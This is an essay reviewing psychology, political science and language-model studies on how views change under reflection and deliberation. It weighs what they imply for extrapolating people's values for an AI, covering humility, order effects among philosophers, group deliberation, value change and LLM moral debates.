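How long an AI would have to wait for Fred depends on how people's views change when they reflect. Psychologists and political scientists have studied this, and their results can test some assumptions behind the arguments about extrapolated volition, such as that humility leaves people undecided, or that training protects people from being swayed by the order in which they hear arguments. The results can't show where an extrapolated person would end up, because nobody has observed ideal reflection. The people in these studies thought for minutes, days or weeks, with ordinary biases and incomplete information, and the language models that researchers have tested aren't idealized reasoners either.

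### Humility and strong opinions

If humility left people without verdicts, humble people should hold weaker opinions than others. Koetke and Schumann (2024), in *Is intellectual humility polarized too*, tested this in nine surveys with 3,248 participants. In eight of the surveys, participants rated statements such as "I accept that my beliefs and attitudes may be wrong" and reported how strongly they identified with their political ideology. Humbler people identified with it slightly less strongly, but the difference was very small and probably statistically significant only because the sample was large. The ninth survey used a more detailed questionnaire and asked how certain people were that their political views were correct. Humbler people were not significantly less certain.

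This is evidence against the simplest version of the conflict, in which people must choose between doubting themselves and holding a firm view. However, participants rated their own humility, and someone can agree that their beliefs may be wrong without applying this to their views on abortion or immigration. People can also identify strongly with an ideology without having reached a verdict on every question it covers.

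*People with strong political beliefs can still be intellectually humble, study finds* (Dolan, 2025) reports that humbler people were somewhat more liberal in seven of the eight surveys that used the shorter questionnaire. Koetke doesn't know whether humility makes people more liberal, liberal views make people humbler, or something else explains both. If humility changes people's politics, designers who required extrapolated people to be humble would unintentionally favor one political side.

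*Intellectual humility in the sociopolitical domain*, a survey of 587 American adults by Krumrei-Mancuso and Newman, found that humility about one's political views was distinct from apathy and associated with less hostility toward political opponents. *Intellectual humility is linked to less political and religious polarization* (Dolan, 2025) describes later research in which this kind of link often remained after researchers accounted for how strongly people held their beliefs. Some philosophers still argue that humility can lead people to lose their convictions or stop caring about politics. Surveys taken at one time can't rule this out, because they don't track whether people's convictions weaken as they become humbler.

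### Whether humble people know how much they know

An AI that relied on a humble person's credences would need them to be accurate, but humility might make people underconfident. *Links between intellectual humility and acquiring knowledge* (Krumrei-Mancuso, Haggard and colleagues, 2019) reports five studies with 1,189 participants in total. Humbler people had more general knowledge and were less likely to claim knowledge they didn't have. But they also tended to underestimate their cognitive ability, which was about the same as other people's.

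The results for ability were mixed. PsyPost's *Intellectually humble people tend to possess more knowledge, study finds* (2019) reports that in the first study, people low in humility overestimated how well they would do on tests of vocabulary, arithmetic, reasoning and spatial skills. Krumrei-Mancuso and colleagues suggest that the findings may differ because the studies used several humility questionnaires that measure slightly different things.

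Whitcomb and colleagues predicted that humble people would tend to hold each belief with the confidence it merits. These studies partly support that prediction for factual knowledge, but they suggest humble people can underestimate their own abilities. If people are similarly underconfident about their moral reasoning, an AI that took their credences at face value would give their views too little weight.

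### Moral beliefs as probabilities

Calibrated confidence also requires people to have credences in moral claims, which many people may find unnatural. In *Intellectual Humility and Probabilistic Belief*, Nelson, McGregor and Lombrozo imagine Blake and Ping, who both believe that nuclear power is safe. Blake simply believes it, while Ping thinks it has some probability of being true. If asked for a number, both might say 80%, but only Ping normally thinks about the question in terms of probability.

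In Nelson and colleagues' first study, 279 students said whether they agreed with each of 20 claims about politics, religion, morality and science. For each claim, they then chose between two descriptions of their belief, "I believe this is true" and "I believe this is true with some probability". On average, they chose the second description for 8.7 of the 20 beliefs. They chose it more often for scientific beliefs than for moral, political or religious ones, even after the researchers accounted for the students' confidence in each belief. They were less likely to choose it for beliefs they considered morally good to hold.

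General humility did not predict which description students chose. Nelson and colleagues then asked 269 American adults about five political beliefs and another 270 about five moral beliefs. This time they also measured humility about each belief, for example by asking whether the person's views on marijuana laws were as likely to be wrong as other views. People were more likely to treat a belief as a probability if they were humble about that belief. For a moral belief, an increase of one standard deviation in humility multiplied the odds by about 2.5. A person otherwise equally likely to choose either description would then choose the probabilistic one about 71% of the time.

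When people are humble about a moral belief, they often express it as a probability and still lean toward one side. An AI could use that lean, but not a refusal to judge. However, participants had to say whether they agreed or disagreed with each claim before they described their belief, so the study could not detect anyone who would rather have suspended judgment. Everyone also eventually had to give a percentage, even people who had said their belief was not a matter of probability. If someone says 80% only because a form requires a number, it isn't clear that they have a credence of 0.8 for an AI to use.

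### Training people to reason more wisely

Surveys that compare humble people with others can't show what would happen if one person became humbler, as they might during extrapolation. In *Training for Wisdom*, Grossmann, Dorfman and colleagues (2021) tried to make people humbler by having them keep a diary. At the end of each day, participants wrote about a recent social event, some in the first person and others in the third person, referring to themselves by name. Writing in the third person was meant to help people step back from their immediate concerns.

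Before and after the diary period, participants recalled a recent conflict or annoying encounter and wrote down their thoughts about it. Two raters who did not know the hypothesis scored each account from 1 to 5 on intellectual humility, recognition that situations change, attention to other people's perspectives, search for compromise, and search for a resolution.

In the first experiment, 149 people, mostly students, began a four-week diary. Those who wrote in the third person improved by about 0.13 points on average, while those who wrote in the first person barely changed. This difference in improvement was statistically significant, but the groups' final scores did not differ significantly. The second experiment had 406 participants, lasted a week and added a group with no instructions about pronouns. The third-person group gained about 0.31 points, compared with 0.16 for the first-person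 group and 0.13 for the group without instructions. This time the third-person group's final scores were also significantly higher, but the difference was small.

The results for the separate features are the most relevant to extrapolation. In both experiments, people who wrote in the third person showed more humility and wrote more about resolving the conflict. Their humility therefore didn't stop at appreciating the situation's complexity, as critics of perspectival metacognition might have feared. However, the raters scored how much people wrote about finding a resolution, not whether they found one or whether it was good. The conflicts were also everyday quarrels, where both sides often know roughly what a fair solution would look like.

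An experiment on political opinions tested more directly whether becoming humbler weakens people's views. In *Political Extremism Is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding*, Fernbach, Rogers and colleagues (2013) asked people to explain in detail how a policy worked. Participants realized they understood it less well than they had thought, and their opinions of it became more moderate. When Crawford and Ruscio (2021) repeated the experiment in *Asking People to Explain Complex Policies Does Not Increase Political Moderation*, participants again lowered their estimates of their understanding, but their opinions did not become more moderate. People can apparently discover a gap in their knowledge without becoming less sure of the opinion that depended on it. Humility therefore need not leave them undecided, but this also suggests that they may not apply it to the opinions it should affect.

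People may also find self-doubt hard to sustain. *Two forms of intellectual humility have opposite links to mental health* (Dolan, 2026) describes research by Michael Prinzing and colleagues, including a two-year study of 2,526 students at 14 American colleges. Students who respected other people's ideas and wanted to learn from them tended to find more meaning in life and to have fewer symptoms of depression. Those who often questioned their own opinions tended to find less meaning and to be more anxious and depressed. The study can't show whether the self-doubt came first, since depression could also make people dwell on their mistakes. But if questioning oneself is unpleasant, real people have a motive to stop early. An extrapolation that removed this motive might produce much more doubt than the person would have reached alone.

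### Order effects among philosophers

Professional philosophers probably come closest to being people with long training in moral reflection. If such training made moral judgment independent of how a person reaches it, the order in which philosophers consider cases should affect them less than it affects other people.

In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) tested this with pairs of hypothetical cases. Many involved the doctrine of double effect, which says that causing harm as a side effect can be permissible when causing the same harm as a means is not. In a standard pair, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In one case, someone can save them by turning the trolley onto a track where it will kill one person, and in the other, by pushing a man in front of it. People who have just condemned the push may be more reluctant to approve of turning the trolley,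 even though the turning case itself is the same.

The order of the cases affected philosophers about as much as it affected other academics and people outside universities. It also affected which general principles philosophers endorsed afterward. This is more troubling than an effect on one judgment, because a philosopher who accepted a principle due to the order of two trolley cases might then apply it to war or medicine.

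In *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise, and Reflection* (2015), Schwitzgebel and Cushman repeated the trolley test and added a test of wording, based on a well-known problem in which a disease threatens 600 people. One description of a policy says that 200 people will be saved, and the other describes the same outcome by saying that 400 will die. People tend to favor the policy more when they read about the lives saved. Philosophers were as vulnerable to both effects as other academics were. Schwitzgebel and Cushman made some participants wait before answering and encouraged them to think about other versions of the case or other ways of describing it, but this did not reduce either effect. The effects were also no smaller among philosophers who said they were experts on the issue, had a stable opinion about it or already knew about the problem.

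These results show that brief reflection and ordinary expertise are not enough to make moral judgments independent of the route by which people reach them, but they don't show that most moral judgments depend on it. If 60% of people approve of an act when they see the cases in one order and 50% approve in the other, the order could have changed as few as 10% of people's answers. Schwitzgebel and Cushman also chose difficult cases on which people's intuitions conflict. Order would probably change fewer answers in clear cases, such as whether torturing children for fun is wrong.

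The results also bear on the suggestion that Fred could correct for his reading order if an AI told him where other orders would have led. Philosophers who know about order effects usually can't tell whether a different order would have changed a particular answer, or in which direction, so they have nothing specific to correct. Schwitzgebel and Cushman did not test what people do when they are given that information. Researchers could test this by showing people how similar participants answered in the other order and letting them revise their judgments.

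### Where moral philosophers disagree

Philosophers can also compare their conclusions over decades, yet they still disagree about the main theories of ethics. *Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers, 2023) reports a survey that 1,785 philosophers answered in 2020. About 37% accepted or leaned toward virtue ethics, which centers on good character. About 32% favored deontology and 31% consequentialism, which judges acts by their results. Respondents could endorse more than one theory.

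In the previous survey, in 2009, about 26% favored deontology, 24% consequentialism and 18% virtue ethics, while 32% gave some other answer. Support for virtue ethics seems to have doubled since then, but the figures are difficult to compare because the format changed. In 2009, someone who saw merit in several theories was more likely to be counted under "other". There is no sign in either survey that one theory is winning.

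Philosophers agree more about some particular cases than about moral theories. In a 2020 survey, about 63% said that one should turn a trolley away from five people and toward one, while 13% said that one should not. About 56% opposed pushing a man off a footbridge to stop the trolley and save five people, while 22% favored it. Such agreement is more useful to an AI than agreement on a theory would be. But trolley cases are among the most familiar in philosophy, and an AI would face many choices that nobody has discussed.

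The disagreement over theories may also be weak evidence about ideal reflection. Philosophers earn recognition by defending distinctive positions, and the surveys cover questions that are still open. Nobody would think to include a question on which philosophers converged long ago, such as whether slavery is permissible. Still, most respondents favored at least one theory, which suggests that decades of exposure to good opposing arguments need not leave people undecided.

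### Discussion in mixed and like-minded groups

CEV extrapolates people who have "grown up farther together", so it matters whether people's views converge when they talk to each other. Two American experiments had opposite results.

*What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie, 2007) describes an experiment with 63 people from two Colorado cities. Those from Boulder were mostly liberal, and those from Colorado Springs were mostly conservative. They discussed climate change, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples in small groups with others from their own city, and gave their opinions anonymously before and after. The Boulder groups became more liberal on all three issues, and the Colorado Springs groups became more conservative. Views within each group converged, while the gap between the two cities grew.

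Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021), in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*, studied America in One Room. At this September 2019 event, more than 500 registered voters, selected to represent the country, spent a long weekend near Dallas discussing immigration, health care, the economy, the environment and foreign policy. Republicans and Democrats moved closer together on many of the most divisive proposals. For example, Republican support for making undocumented immigrants return home before they could apply to live in the United States fell from 79% to 40%, and Democrats became less enthusiastic about some of the most expensive spending programs. A control group that answered the same questions without attending did not show comparable changes, so news events probably don't explain the result.

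The composition of the groups could explain much of the difference, even if everyone reasoned equally well. Suppose each supporter of a policy knows two good arguments for it, each opponent knows two against it, and no two people know the same argument. A group of six supporters will hear 12 arguments for the policy and none against. A group of three supporters and three opponents will hear six on each side. If everyone updates on what they hear, the first group will become nearly certain while the second becomes more moderate. People also like to fit in with those around them, which would push a like-minded group in the same direction.

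The two experiments also differed in format. At America in One Room, trained moderators led the discussions, participants received balanced briefing materials, and experts with different views answered their questions. Participants gave their opinions privately and didn't have to agree on a group verdict. The Colorado groups discussed each issue briefly, without moderators or balanced materials, and tried to reach a shared position. Because the experiments differed in several ways at once, comparing them can't show how much each difference mattered.

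Extrapolated people would know the same arguments, which removes one cause of the shift in views in Colorado. But designers would still have to decide whom each person talks to during the extrapolation. If people grew up farther within their present communities, they might diverge as Boulder and Colorado Springs did. Mixing people at random might bring their views closer together, but people who chose to live among others who share their values could object that the designers had disrupted their communities to get agreement.

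The agreement in Dallas also had limits. The parties moved closer on policies, but this may be more because participants learned how the policies would work than because their values changed. Organizers chose the proposals for discussion and approved the briefing materials. A better test for extrapolation would be to give two groups different but equally balanced materials and see whether they ended up with the same opinions.

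### How values have changed over decades

The World Values Survey has questioned people in many countries since 1981, so it covers much longer periods than any experiment. According to Forethought's summary, the survey has found that as societies industrialize and then come to depend more on knowledge and services, people tend to move from traditional values toward secular ones, and from a concern with survival toward self-expression. Forethought adds that democracy is now so widely respected that most undemocratic governments pretend to be democratic, which would have seemed bizarre 200 years ago.

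Countries' values can change in the same direction and still grow further apart. Suppose that support for divorce rises from 40% to 80% in one country and from 20% to 30% in another. Both countries have become more liberal, but the gap between them has grown from 20 points to 50. Jackson and Medvedev (2024), in *Worldwide divergence of values*, found something like this in World Values Survey data from 76 countries between 1981 and 2022. Overall, values became less similar around the world, especially those concerning tolerance and self-expression, with rich Western countries moving away from the rest. However, countries in the same region became more alike.

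Where values have converged, better moral reasoning is only one possible explanation. Forethought gives three others:

- **Historical accident:** One wave of liberal values happened to spread, and another could have spread instead. If China had industrialized first, for example, modern values might be less individualistic.
- **Economic conditions:** Liberal and egalitarian values may suit modern economies and help the societies that hold them to prosper. This advantage could disappear if AI made human labor worthless.
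- **Pressure to conform:** Countries that trade with one another and want to avoid war have reasons to adopt similar values.

The evidence partly fits each of these explanations. Jackson and Medvedev found that countries with similar average incomes tended to hold similar values, which supports the economic explanation. The growing similarity between neighbors could result from contact and pressure to conform, but neighbors also share histories and often develop economically at the same time. The explanations are compatible, and their relative importance may vary from one value to another.

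These explanations for the spread of liberal values have different implications for extrapolation. If the values spread by accident, people who reflected from a different historical starting point might reach different ones. If economic conditions explain them, the result may depend on whether the AI imagines people as workers or as people who never need to work. If people conform because they need to trade, the values of extrapolated people who no longer needed one another might diverge. Reflection would lead to the same values in all these circumstances only if people could also recognize good reasons for them.

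Forethought also warns against treating the trend as evidence that people are approaching the truth. Modern people judge the past by modern values, so they would see progress in almost any change that led to their own views. Some of the clearest improvements happened because mistreated people organized and demanded better treatment. People who do not yet exist cannot do this, and neither can the roughly 200 million chickens that humans kill each day. The history of moral change may therefore be a poor guide to what people would conclude about future people.

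Finally, the World Values Survey usually interviews different people in each round. A country's average can shift because younger generations replace older ones, even if no individual changes their mind. The survey therefore measures change in populations rather than the change within one person that Fred's convergence over time concerns. A study that followed the same people for decades would be more relevant, but it would still mix the effects of reflection with those of age, wealth and social pressure.

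### Language models in moral debates

To predict the results of reflection, an AI would probably have to simulate most of it, and researchers can already run thousands of moral debates between language models. In *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), Sachdeva and van Nuenen had GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash discuss who was to blame in 1,000 everyday dilemmas. The dilemmas came from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask who was in the wrong.

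In one format, two models gave their verdicts at the same time, read each other's reasons and could then revise. GPT-4.1 changed its verdict in only about 0.6% to 3.1% of cases, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash changed theirs in 28% to 41%. In the other format, the models took turns, so later speakers saw earlier verdicts before giving their own. GPT-4.1 tended to conform to those earlier verdicts, even though it had rarely revised in the first format. Gemini 2.0 Flash also tended to conform, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so much less.

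This resembles the averaging model in which the least deferential person has the most influence. Suppose two models disagree, and in the next round the first has a 2% chance of switching sides and the second, independently, has a 35% chance. The chance that only the second switches is 0.98 × 0.35, or about 34%, and the chance that only the first switches is 0.02 × 0.65, or about 1%. When they agree after that round, they therefore adopt the first model's original verdict about 96% of the time. Someone who saw only the final agreement might think good arguments had produced it.

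*Synthetic Socratic Debates* (2025) had AI agents argue about 131 relationship dilemmas, using personas that varied in age, gender, country, class, political ideology and personality. Ideology and personality had the most effect on the agents' initial views and on who persuaded whom. The agents also became more confident during the debates, judging by the probabilities the model gave to its possible answers. They had heard one another's arguments but received no new facts about the dilemmas. Since the dilemmas have no agreed answers, nobody can tell whether the extra confidence was justified.

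These models differ from extrapolated people. They may change a verdict more because they learned from human ratings to agree than because they heard a good argument. The three models in Sachdeva and van Nuenen's main debates also predate the current generation and were not reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. A reasoning model might depend less on who speaks first. Researchers could test this by running the same dilemmas in every speaking order and counting how many final verdicts change. Designers would need that figure before using such a model to predict what Fred would conclude.
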